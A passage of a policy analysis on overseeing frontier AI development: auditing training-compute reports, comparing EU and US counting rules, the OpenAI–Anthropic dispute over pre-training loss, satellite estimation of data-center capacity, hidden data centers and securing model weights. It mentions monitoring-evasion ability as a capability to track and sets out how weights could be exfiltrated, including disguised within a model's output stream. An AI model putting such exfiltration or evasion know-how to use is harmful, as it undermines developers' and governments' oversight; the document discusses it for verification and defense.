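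The peak speed depends on the number format. Chips typically run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so an official who assumed the wrong format could be off by a factor of two. Utilization is usually between 20% and 60% for language models, according to Erben and colleagues. If the official knew only this range, the run in the example could have used anywhere from 1.6 × 10^26 to 4.7 × 10^26 FLOP.

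### Comparing the records

The two formulas draw on different records, so an auditor can use one to check the other. Design documents and data logs give the number of parameters and tokens. The scheduler, the software that assigns the cluster's jobs to chips, logs the number of chips and hours used, and a cloud provider's bills should match those logs.

Suppose a company reports 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, based on its parameters and tokens, but the scheduler's log shows that the job occupied 100,000 H100s for 90 days. Both can be true only if utilization was about 15%, which is below the usual range. Perhaps the run went badly. The company may also have understated the size of the model, or the chips may have spent some of the time on work that the company left out of the total. An auditor can identify these questions without testing the model.

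There is a trap here. Engineers usually calculate utilization from the number of tokens the model processes per second:

$$U = \frac{6 \times P \times (D / L)}{N \times H}$$

If the auditor puts this value of U into the hardware formula, the hardware terms cancel and the result is 6 × P × D again. The two totals will then agree even if the company has misstated the parameter or token count. A safer check is to take the chip-hours from the cloud provider's bills, calculate the utilization they imply, and judge whether that figure is plausible.

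Erben and colleagues compared Epoch AI's estimates of training compute for 23 models, each estimated by both methods. The two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. Earlier work had put the largest gap at about a factor of two. Erben and colleagues suggest using the geometric mean (the square root of the two estimates multiplied together), which would be within about 18% of each estimate in the average case. They also suggest that regulators treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. That threshold seems too lenient given their own data, in which even a threefold gap would be unusual enough to justify questions.

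The auditor can calculate training compute from total chip-hours and average utilization, without a log for every chip. Complete logs from a cluster of 100,000 chips would be huge and messy, since some piece of hardware fails about every half hour. Failures have little effect on the result. They interrupted Llama 3's training every three hours but lowered utilization by only about 1%.

These comparisons catch mistakes and careless understatement better than fraud, because a company that controls all the records can falsify them consistently. Falsification is harder when a cloud provider keeps its own records, though less so if the developer splits a run among several providers or belongs to the same company as its provider. If a company never declares a run, there are no figures to compare, but officials who know how many chips the company has can ask what all of them were doing.

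### What counts toward the total

Two companies can do this arithmetic correctly and still report figures that aren't comparable, because they included different work. Pre-training once dominated the total, so it hardly mattered how a company counted the rest. Erben and colleagues estimate that one stage of fine-tuning for Llama 3 405B added about 1% to its pre-training compute. DeepSeek used about 20% of its R1 model's compute for post-training, mostly to improve reasoning. According to a comment on the LessWrong forum post *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, reinforcement learning used almost as much compute as pre-training in xAI's Grok 4.

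In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and software adjusts its weights to favor the attempts that scored well. Making the attempts can take far more computation than learning from them. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that taught itself the board game Go, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move and about 10^11 to learn from it. For a language model, writing an attempt takes about two operations per parameter per token, and learning from it takes six. If the developer discards nine attempts out of ten, it uses 20 operations to write attempts for every six it uses to learn. A company that applied the 6 × P × D formula only to the tokens it kept would omit more than three-quarters of the computation.

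The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose AI models cover many of these cases. Under the guidelines, a developer should count all computing that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes generating synthetic data (text written by a model for use in training) unless the data is publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the computing for all 100. It can leave out experiments that contributed only through what its staff learned from them. The developer may use any method of estimation if it believes the result is accurate to within 30%.

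In the U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act, total training compute includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning "or other substantial modification".

| Computing spent on | EU guidelines | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Counts | Not mentioned |
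| Generating publicly accessible synthetic data | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| Training a "teacher" model whose outputs the new model learns from | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| Training a reward model, which scores attempts during reinforcement learning | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| Failed experiments and exploratory research | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | Excluded | Not mentioned |

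The differences could decide whether a model falls under the law. A company might spend 7 × 10^25 FLOP on pre-training, 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, 2 × 10^25 on private synthetic data and 4 × 10^25 on failed experiments. Under the European rules its total is 1.1 × 10^26. If the FRONTIER Act doesn't cover synthetic data, the American total is 9 × 10^25, just below the threshold of 10^26. Counting everything, including the failed experiments, gives 1.5 × 10^26. The permitted error matters too, since a true value 30% below the European total would also fall under 10^26.

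The bill's reference to "substantial modification" is also puzzling. Elsewhere the bill defines the term as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as releasing its weights, but most such changes use no training compute. The Commerce Department could clarify this in the criteria it would have to write for the term.

Another open question is who must count the original run when one company modifies another's model. According to the law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the European guidelines treat the modifier as the provider of a new model only if it uses more than a third of the original's compute. They also treat all later training by the original developer as part of the same model. The FRONTIER Act has no such cutoff, so one could read it to mean that a startup that lightly fine-tunes a very large open model has trained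 its own frontier model.

Erben and colleagues would not count the compute used to generate synthetic data that other developers could reuse, partly because it is hard to tell which model wrote the data, although they acknowledge that a recital in the AI Act lists synthetic data generation. They would also let developers skip detailed tracking of techniques that together use less than 20% of total compute. Both proposals would reduce paperwork, but a 20% exemption might have hidden the early growth of reinforcement learning, which went from a negligible share of compute to a major one within a couple of years.

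Officials wouldn't have to settle every question in advance if companies reported each kind of compute on a separate line. Each government could then add up the lines that count under its own law. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar system, in which a national register lists the compute used in training, retraining and post-training. Developers would review the register twice a year.

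### What officials can infer from compute

The case for compute as a warning sign rests on scaling laws, which are regularities that researchers have found by training models of many sizes. In a common form,

$$L(C) = L_\infty + a\,C^{-b}$$

where L is the loss, $L_\infty$ is the part of it that no amount of training removes, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to the data. If b were 0.05, for example, ten times the compute would remove about 11% of the reducible loss. Erben and colleagues show the pattern across 231 language models, with larger runs generally reaching lower loss. A planned run several times larger than any before it is therefore a reason to expect new abilities, and officials can know about it before there is anything to test.

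For this reason, Erben and colleagues recommend using compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models at a given time, rather than to track a fixed level of ability. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* quotes the Commission as calling compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". The Commission still considers it the best approach available for now.

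More efficient algorithms have considerably weakened that case. In early December 2026, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote on X that people tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including ones that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP per training run, and many took far less, according to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). McCandlish's figures may not include all the later training that the American laws count. But if the full totals are also below 10^26 FLOP, some of the world's most capable models fall outside the legal definition of a frontier model.

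Other developers report similar gains. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, the AI company Magic reports a more than tenfold gain in pre-training efficiency, and writes that Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Meta's Muse Spark point to gains of 2.5 and 3.3 times over the earlier Kimi K2. With a tenfold gain, a model that once needed 10^26 FLOP needs 10^25. A fixed compute threshold then misses models it would once have caught. The FRONTIER Act would make this hard to correct, because it lets the Under Secretary raise the threshold but not lower it.

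The training total excludes computing done while a model is in use. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up at about the time developers began using more computing to produce answers, more reinforcement learning and longer written reasoning. These changes came so close together that Epoch AI could not cleanly separate their effects. One of its four measures, based on a coding test that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Those limits may be why the newer methods helped less there.

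Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one, creates a similar gap. Suppose the 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP model from the first example generates 10^12 tokens of private training text, which takes about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. A student with 10^11 parameters then trains on 10^13 tokens, including that text, which takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Under the European rules, the student's total is 8 × 10^24 FLOP. This is below even the EU's threshold of 10^25, although much of the student's ability may come from a teacher far above that threshold. Dividing the teacher's compute among its students would be arbitrary. It would be easier to ask the developer which models generated its training data.

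An exceptionally large training run deserves attention, but a small one doesn't show that a model is weak. Training compute is therefore useful for early warning, provided that nobody treats a total below the threshold as proof that a model is safe.

Developers now disclose little about training compute or run timing. Most of the closed models in Costa's audit had no public compute estimate, and McCandlish's statement gives only an upper limit, without naming the models it covers. Erben and colleagues argue that every major developer must keep careful accounts of its compute because compute is expensive, so a reporting rule wouldn't require companies to measure anything new.

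### Four dates

Reporting a run's timing avoids most of the problems of counting its compute. The most important dates are the planned start, the end of training, the first internal use and the release.

A developer becomes more certain of when a training run will start as the date approaches. Erben and colleagues estimate that developers plan the infrastructure three to 12 months ahead, choose the model's architecture one to three months ahead, and run small experiments two to six weeks ahead. They commit chips to the final run in the last days or weeks before it starts. Erben and colleagues recommend that companies notify the government at this last stage, when the plans are firm but most of the money is still unspent. Training then typically takes two to six months, so testers would have about two months to prepare before the run ended even if the company gave notice on the first day.

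The scheduler's log records when the main training job started. The end is less clear because developers alternate post-training with tests and may eventually update their models continuously. A company could instead report the date of each version of the weights that it puts to use. First internal use also needs a definition, since staff routinely try out half-trained versions. It could be defined as the first day that anyone outside the training and testing teams used the model for their work, which access logs would record. The release date is usually public, but it comes too late to give much warning.

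Companies have a reason to keep the earlier dates confidential because, as Belfield notes, competitors could change their plans to release first. He argues that sharing them with a government shouldn't raise antitrust concerns, though sharing them with a select group of competitors might.

Anthropic's delay shows that a date can be exact while its importance is disputed. Amodei (2026) put the delay at six weeks or more in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He announced it on November 30, so the public learned of the original November start only at the end of that month. A passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) calls six weeks a very substantial delay because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

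Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), a response from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, called the essay a step in the right direction but argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. It added that this would probably require international coordination, because the US lead over China is far shorter than that. An official should record the length of the delay as a fact and any estimate of its effect as a forecast, because the effect depends on how AI research will progress.

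The date of first internal use matters because a company can have stronger models than any it has released. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic published charts with data points for three unreleased models, dated August, September and November 2026. 机器之心 reported that the November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. A government that relied on release dates would have had no record of these three models.

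### A precise measurement with a disputed meaning

Those charts were part of an exchange about pre-training loss, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, started on November 22 by publishing the company's own record. On text that a model didn't see in training, the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i$$

Here n is the number of tokens in the text, and p_i is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gave every correct token a probability of one half, the loss would be 0.69. Researchers also quote perplexity, which is e raised to the loss. In this example it is 2, as if the model were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

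Measuring loss requires running the model, so loss isn't strictly independent of evaluation, but it avoids much of what makes other tests unreliable. Nobody has to write prompts, grade answers or try to elicit the model's best performance, and training software routinely records loss.

OpenAI's record of pretraining loss covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of the company's own code. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to this record. They show loss falling by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

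The measurement itself may be flawed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI admits the sample of code is small, and that the figures may not correct for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. He also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's suggestion that the shape of the curve is an artifact, but doubts it. The larger disagreement is about what the fall in loss means for capability.

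Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and published its own loss curve. He values loss as a research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training, but loss doesn't reflect what the model learns afterward from reinforcement learning. The table gives some of his examples, as listed by a Japanese news site in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The capability scores come from an index Anthropic uses internally.

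| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores below both o1 and o3. Pachocki had proposed that developers agree on limits based on loss and other measurements and not cross them until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3, as 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) notes in describing Kaplan's argument. Kaplan adds that developers could make their loss look worse with almost no effort, without weakening the model, and that a limit might push them toward reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. He would also track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much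 AI speeds up AI research, all of which are harder to measure than loss.

His objections are stronger against limiting loss than against reporting it, because a company has little reason to disguise its loss if nothing happens when the figure passes a certain point. Reports would still need a common standard. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own data and in their own units, so readers can compare the shapes of their curves but not the values.

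A government could keep a secret sample of text, have each developer measure its models on it, and divide the result by the number of characters instead of tokens. This is feasible but takes more care than the simple formula suggests. Magic did something similar with open-weight models from several companies, using private code. It prepared the test documents with software it had not used for its training data, because models can learn a program's quirks. It also found faults in some of the software that runs the models, and asked another company to verify its baseline figures.

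It would still not explain why loss began to fall so fast. AI may now be speeding up the research. *gw's Shortform* (2026), posted on LessWrong, suggests a more ordinary explanation, that OpenAI struggled for two years to scale up pre-training, then fixed the problems, applied two years of accumulated research and used its spare computing, all at about the same time. On that account, much of the acceleration is a one-time catch-up. METR has also tried to explain why the trend in loss broke while two broad capability indexes kept to their trends. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR hypothesizes that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

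An official with company records of the compute and dates for each of the 13 models could begin to narrow down the explanations without running new tests. If OpenAI's training compute rose sharply in early 2026, that would support the catch-up explanation. If compute barely changed while loss fell seven times as fast, better algorithms or data must explain most of the improvement, and the next question would be how much of that research AI had carried out.

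## Data-center location and capacity, observable from outside

Officials who doubt a company's chip logs can look at the building where the chips run, because outsiders can find a large AI data center and estimate its computing capacity without the company's cooperation. These data centers often cover tens or even hundreds of football fields and need rows of outdoor fans to shed heat. The largest can draw more power than the city of San Diego.

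### Finding a site

The research group Epoch AI keeps a public catalog of these sites, *Data Centers*. In late November 2026, it covered 96 sites with a combined IT power of 15.1 gigawatts. IT power is the electrical capacity of the computing hardware, excluding cooling.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that a search for a data center usually starts with a company announcement, a news report, a social media post or an existing database. The researchers then use satellite images to narrow the location. After reading that Amazon was building data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they scanned images of the county and found a large area of freshly cleared land. The buildings on it matched a known Amazon data center in Indiana.

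From above, a data center can look like a warehouse or a factory. Epoch AI tells them apart by looking for cooling units with fans on top, backup generators lined up beside the building, and an electrical substation nearby. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that a big building with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse. It also warns that many data centers look too generic to find in satellite images without a tip.

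Permits provide some information that images don't. Backup generators usually burn diesel, so a company normally needs an air quality permit, which lists how many generators it will install and how powerful they are. Their combined capacity often matches the site's peak power, though this is less reliable at the largest sites. Utilities also publish power figures. In May 2025 the Memphis utility announced that xAI was receiving 150 megawatts (MW) for its first Colossus data center and had requested 150 MW more. The Federation's analyst had inferred that the site's newest substation supplied about 150 MW by comparing its size with that of an older one.

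These records have gaps. xAI's second Memphis site, Colossus 2, gets power from gas turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. According to SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2*, regulators there let the company run turbines for up to 12 months without a permit. An official who checked only Tennessee's records would have missed the site's main source of power. At the first Colossus site, aerial photographs showed 35 turbines in April 2025, although the company had been offered permits for only 15. xAI began removing the extras after residents complained.

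A satellite image can sometimes show that a data center is in use as well as finished. For a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia, Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer* cites colored streaks on some of the cooling fans as evidence. The streaks appear because the blades were moving when the satellite took the picture.

### Sizing Colossus 2

Cooling equipment is the best outside clue to a site's size, because almost all the electricity that chips use ends up as heat. From the specifications of hundreds of products, Epoch AI worked out how much heat a cooling unit can remove, given its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. It then calculates

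$$\text{IT power} = \frac{\text{capacity per cooling unit} \times \text{number of units}}{\text{cooling overhead}}$$

The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies.

Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* applies this method to a site that SpaceX acquired along with xAI in early 2026. Land clearing began on February 28, 2025, next to an existing building. By September 8, an image showed 121 air-cooled chillers, enough to cool about 200 MW, or roughly 1.7 MW each. By October 19, the turbines in Mississippi looked connected.

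Epoch AI matched that image to SpaceX's later filing for its stock-market listing, which described a first cluster of about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors and 210 MW of "compute power". Epoch AI takes this phrase to mean the power of the chip servers. It multiplies by 1.14 to include other hardware such as networking equipment, which gives 239 MW of IT power. A second cluster with 220 MW of compute power brought total IT power to 490 MW by April 2026. By mid-June SpaceX had added at least another 400 MW of compute power, which brought the current estimate of total IT power to 946 MW.

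The headline figure comes mainly from the company's own filing, and the images support it fairly well. Epoch AI calculated that the cooling visible in June could handle about 850 MW of IT power, 10% below the estimate, and that the turbines could supply about 900 MW, 5% below it.

Epoch AI expects about 80% of its IT power estimates, across all sites, to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a site estimated at 946 MW, that means a range of roughly 680 to 1,320 MW, although the range should be narrower where the company has disclosed its chips. Epoch AI's cooling model gave results between 77% and 118% of reference values from other evidence, but it had been tuned on some of the same data, so errors at new sites could be larger. Misidentifying equipment can also make an estimate badly wrong. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers first mistook air-cooled condensers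 for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. The model doesn't yet cover Amazon's standard buildings, which can hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious outdoor fans.

Even with these errors, the method is good enough to test a company's public claims. In January 2026 Elon Musk said that Colossus 2 had reached 1 gigawatt. The site had cooling for only about 350 MW, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. Epoch AI's current estimate for that month is 239 MW.

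A reporting form would have to specify which equipment its megawatt figures cover. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended version of its listing documents, puts the combined compute power of the two Colossus sites at about 1.0 gigawatt, while Epoch AI's estimates of their IT power add up to almost 1.3 gigawatts. Counting only the chip servers in both figures removes about half of the gap, and the latest expansion may explain some of the rest.

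### From megawatts to operations

To convert power into computing, an analyst needs to know the type of chip. The three expansions of Colossus 2 add up to about 440,000 processors, so each accounts for about 2.15 kilowatts of IT power. Each can perform 5 × 10^15 operations per second with 8-bit numbers, the format that Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs use. Multiplying the two gives the site's theoretical maximum:

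$$440{,}000 \times 5 \times 10^{15} = 2.2 \times 10^{21} \text{ operations per second}$$

Nvidia's older H100 performs 1.979 × 10^15 such operations per second, so Colossus 2 is equivalent to about 1.1 million H100s.

If a company hasn't disclosed its chips, Epoch AI infers the likely type from what the company was buying about three months before the building opened. A wrong guess can distort the estimate of computing capacity because some chips do much more work per watt than others. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranks Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana first, at 1,037 MW, but the site has about a quarter less computing capacity than Colossus 2.

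In 2024, BIS proposed a reporting threshold of 10^20 operations per second for computing clusters. About 20,000 of the Colossus 2 processors, using some 43 MW, would reach it, as would about 50,000 H100s using roughly 65 MW. Such a cluster would need 12 days to perform 10^26 operations at its theoretical maximum. At 40% utilization, it would need about 29 days, or twice that if the company trained with 16-bit numbers.

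The table shows the same calculation for five real sites, using estimates from the pages already mentioned and from Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, *Google Omaha* and *Huawei Horinger*.

| Site | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW | Days to perform 10^26 operations at 40% utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 946 | 1,112,000 | 1,175 | 1.3 |
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | 1,037 | 818,000 | 789 | 1.8 |
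| Colossus 1 | 340 | 276,000 | 812 | 5.3 |
| Omaha (Google) | 237 | 199,000 | 840 | 7.3 |
| Horinger (Huawei) | 170 | 81,000 | 476 | 18 |
| Cluster at the BIS line | about 43 | 50,500 | 1,175 | 29 |

Epoch AI's public catalog could easily omit a cluster at the BIS threshold, because it generally includes American sites only if they will reach about 100 MW when complete. A government would have to ask the owners to find out about all such clusters.

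### Warning, checking and protection

Construction is a government's earliest physical sign that a company will have more computing power. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that the sites in Epoch AI's catalog take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation. Epoch AI already projects that Fairwater Wisconsin will reach 2,263 MW in 2028.

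A company that starts from an existing building can move much faster. SpaceX says it brought the first Colossus cluster online in 122 days inside an old factory, and the first Colossus 2 cluster in 91 days. Colossus 2 took a little under eight months from the first land clearing, which is still short notice for an agency that expected to have years.

Announced dates are less reliable than images. In October 2024 the Emirati company Khazna promised that its data center in Ajman would be operating by the third quarter of 2025. In April 2025 it reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 18 days earlier showed that the builders hadn't finished laying the foundations. The company may have meant something narrower by "steel structures". By then it had also moved completion of the first phase to December 2026, which was more realistic given the progress visible in the images.

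Capacity also limits how much training compute a company can plausibly declare. If a company reported a 60-day run of 10^27 operations at a site the size of Horinger, an official could reject the figure because the site's theoretical maximum over 60 days is about 8 × 10^26.

Developers are more likely to understate the compute used in a training run than to overstate it, and a site's capacity is much less useful for detecting understatement. Colossus 2 could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 32 hours, so a run that size could take place there without any sign outside. The check is getting weaker as sites grow. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

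Knowing a data center's location helps most directly with protecting it. Belfield argues that governments could better assess threats to a training run if they knew which cluster it would use. At Colossus 2, they would also need to protect a power plant in another state and the lines that connect it to the chips.

### Users, leases and foreign sites

From outside, a data center used to train a model looks much like one used to answer users' questions, because both need power and cooling. Epoch AI finds that average power consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance, so a reading below the maximum doesn't reveal what the chips are doing.

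It now looks doubtful that a data center's size reveals its purpose. Belfield wrote in January 2025 that a 1-gigawatt cluster would really be economical only for a frontier training run, since it would be too big for serving users. But Colossus 2 is close to a gigawatt, and Anthropic, the coding company Cursor and SpaceX's own AI division all use it. A site shared this way could host several smaller training runs and serve users at the same time.

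The company that uses the chips often doesn't own them. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to use all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, which belongs to SpaceX, a competitor in building frontier models. The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses* reports that Anthropic pays $15 billion a year for compute. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* reports that, according to announcements from 2025, Oracle or SoftBank would own the hardware at each American Stargate site and OpenAI would use it. A government that counted only the chips each developer owns would badly underestimate the computing capacity available to Anthropic and OpenAI.

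Many leases are secret. For the Omaha site, Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as the user but marks the entry "speculative". The simplest remedy is for owners to report who rents their chips and for developers to report where they train, so that officials can match the two lists.

Images also can't show whether one training run uses several sites. Epoch AI usually treats buildings less than 10 km apart as a single data center, whether or not a network connects them, but the BIS definition of a cluster required a networking speed of at least 300 gigabits per second. Outsiders can estimate a site's computing speed, but they would need network plans or an inspection to tell whether its machines form one cluster or several.

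Satellites work just as well abroad, where a government has less power to demand reports. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's Horinger site has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. It based the estimate on images, cooling equipment, company disclosures and what it knew about the supply and efficiency of Huawei's chips. The comparison is useful for judging how far ahead American companies are.

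It is harder to tell who uses the chips at foreign sites. The proposed BIS rule covered American companies, including their foreign branches, so a foreign owner of a cluster abroad would not have had to report it. An American developer that rented the cluster would still have had to report a large training run. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses compute without "know your customer" checks, in which computing providers verify their clients' identities.

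### Chip sales as a second check

Sales records can show who owns AI chips even when the chips' locations are unknown. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. At the time, Epoch AI had located the buildings for only 15% of all the chips. Its catalog has since grown, and in early December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the catalog covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

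With both kinds of record, an official can compare a company's purchases with the capacity of its known sites. If the company bought 500,000 chips and its sites have room for 300,000, the other 200,000 may be in storage, in transit, or in a building that officials don't know about. As few as 50,000 H100s would be enough to build a cluster at the BIS threshold.

Public data on data centers and chip ownership don't yet provide two fully independent checks. Epoch AI used data-center evidence to estimate xAI's chip holdings, and relied on it partly for Amazon's. To avoid circular reasoning, it uses only the independent portions of the ownership data when it infers what chips a site contains, but that leaves less evidence for those companies. A government could get invoices and shipping records from the chip sellers.

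Tracing AI chips would be easier than tracing most products because so few companies make the parts. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces almost all advanced logic chips, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes using purchase records to verify what countries declare. It argues that even classified government programs will probably have bought their chips through traceable channels at some point. Resale and smuggling would make these records less reliable over time unless someone also tracked where the chips went.

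### Hidden data centers

Most research on concealment concerns treaties between rival countries, where a government might spend billions to hide a site. Koopmanschap and Barten compared three tasks that such a treaty would require: monitoring known sites, tracking new chips, and finding hidden sites. They expect the first two to remain feasible even for small amounts of computing. Finding hidden sites becomes infeasible first as the amount of computing shrinks. Satellites reliably detect facilities above 10 MW, or about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones.

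A site at that limit would have a fifth of the computing speed in the BIS definition of a cluster, but at 40% utilization it could perform 10^26 operations in about 146 days. A developer could therefore carry out a reportable training run in a building that satellites might overlook and that the cluster rule didn't cover. Only the separate duty to report training runs would have applied, and compliance would have depended on the developer's honesty.

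More efficient chips will make data centers easier to hide. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW and the improvement in performance per watt at about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, the same computing would need only 10 MW after about five and a half years. According to the paper, some aircraft carriers have reactors that produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a state could power a large secret site without using the public grid. Finding a 10 MW site would also mean picking it out from many others, since the world already had about 500 data centers above that size in 2023.

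*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a country could train models on the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in an undersea data center, but only under demanding conditions. Once running, the site might be completely hidden. Heat sensors would probably work only in very shallow or calm water, and listening for the site would depend on inspection rights. But building or repairing it would require cable-laying ships and fabrication yards, which radar and optical satellites can observe. The authors think detection is much more likely during this work.

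*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes monitoring a country's declared sites with inspections, security cameras that would show anyone removing or tampering with chips, and checks for hidden rooms. Supplier documents could help find undeclared sites, because data centers need many specialized parts besides chips. According to the paper, an underwater site or one with strong operational security would be hard to detect with these methods. Spies and whistleblowers could help somewhat, although a smaller site employs fewer people who might talk.

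These problems are less serious for a government that wants reports from its own companies. A domestic developer needs permits, power contracts, lenders and construction workers, so a large site would be hard to hide. The developer is more likely to describe a known site vaguely or incompletely. Officials can check its description against images and permits, and by visiting the site if they have the right to do so.

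### What to publish

Publishing a list of data centers could help attackers choose targets. Belfield considers the worry that naming the cluster used for a particular run would increase the risk of a cyberattack. He replies that clusters are becoming so large that the location of a frontier run will be increasingly obvious, and that a site's power source is often visible by satellite anyway. He would still restrict the full details to trusted recipients, such as the company's home government, if publishing them increased the risk.

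Anyone can already look up the location, owner, estimated power and cooling equipment of Colossus 2, and a hostile intelligence service has better satellite imagery than Epoch AI. An official list of the very largest sites would give such a service almost no new information. A complete list might give it more, because the public catalog misses many smaller sites.

His reply is weaker for training runs. If several companies share a site and one company rents several sites, a satellite image won't show which building holds a particular model. A government could reasonably publish the location and approximate power of large sites but keep confidential which runs happen at which sites. Publishing the site data would also let outsiders check what companies report. Someone who knew both the site and the end date of a run would know where and when to look for the finished weights.

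## Protection of model weights, checked by inspection

A frontier model's weights contain the result of all the computing, data and research that went into it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research organization RAND, cited training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief could avoid nearly all of that expense. To run a stolen copy, the thief would need suitable chips and knowledge of the model's architecture, which they might work out from the weights. RAND put the cost of the chips at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The developer could not monitor the copy, restrict its use or get it back. By RAND's count, at least one and arguably two of the most capable models of their time had leaked by early 2024, one from Meta and one from the French company Mistral.

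### What protects the weights

Few of the employees who use a model need to copy it, so a developer can give most staff a software interface that returns answers without exposing the weights, and limit direct access to a small group. Some of RAND's experts said the weights could not be secure unless this group shrank to the low tens of people, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. The developer can also require a second person to approve sensitive requests, log every request, and keep all copies on a few central servers.

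Frontier weights take up terabytes, so a limit on outgoing data can slow a theft. If S is the size of the weights in bytes and R is the fastest rate at which data can leave, in bits per second, copying them takes at least

$$T = \frac{8S}{R} \text{ seconds}$$

Stealing two terabytes of model weights over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 27 minutes. If hardware limited the connection to 10 megabits per second, the theft would take 18.5 days, which would give the company time to notice.

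Limits on outgoing data must still let the model's answers through. A service that produces a million tokens per second sends out about 4 megabytes of text per second. A thief who took over that whole stream could remove the weights in under six days, though customers would notice. Removing the weights disguised as 1% of the stream would take about 19 months. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to work under, while others thought they would help little and badly disrupt legitimate use.

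Hardware can also protect weights while chips are using them. In confidential computing, the weights stay encrypted except inside a protected part of the processor, so even someone who controls the rest of the machine can't read them. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported this technique, although it was not ready for production use in mid-2024.

These protections do little if a trusted employee takes a bribe, so companies also vet and monitor staff. The table shows how an inspector could check each measure.

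| Arrangement | Records that show it exists | A test of whether it works |
|---|---|---|
| Few people can reach the weights | Access lists | Try to reach them from an ordinary employee's account |
| A second person approves sensitive requests | Approval rules and logs | Submit a request without approval |
| Copies stay on central servers | Inventory of copies | Search laptops and other servers for more |
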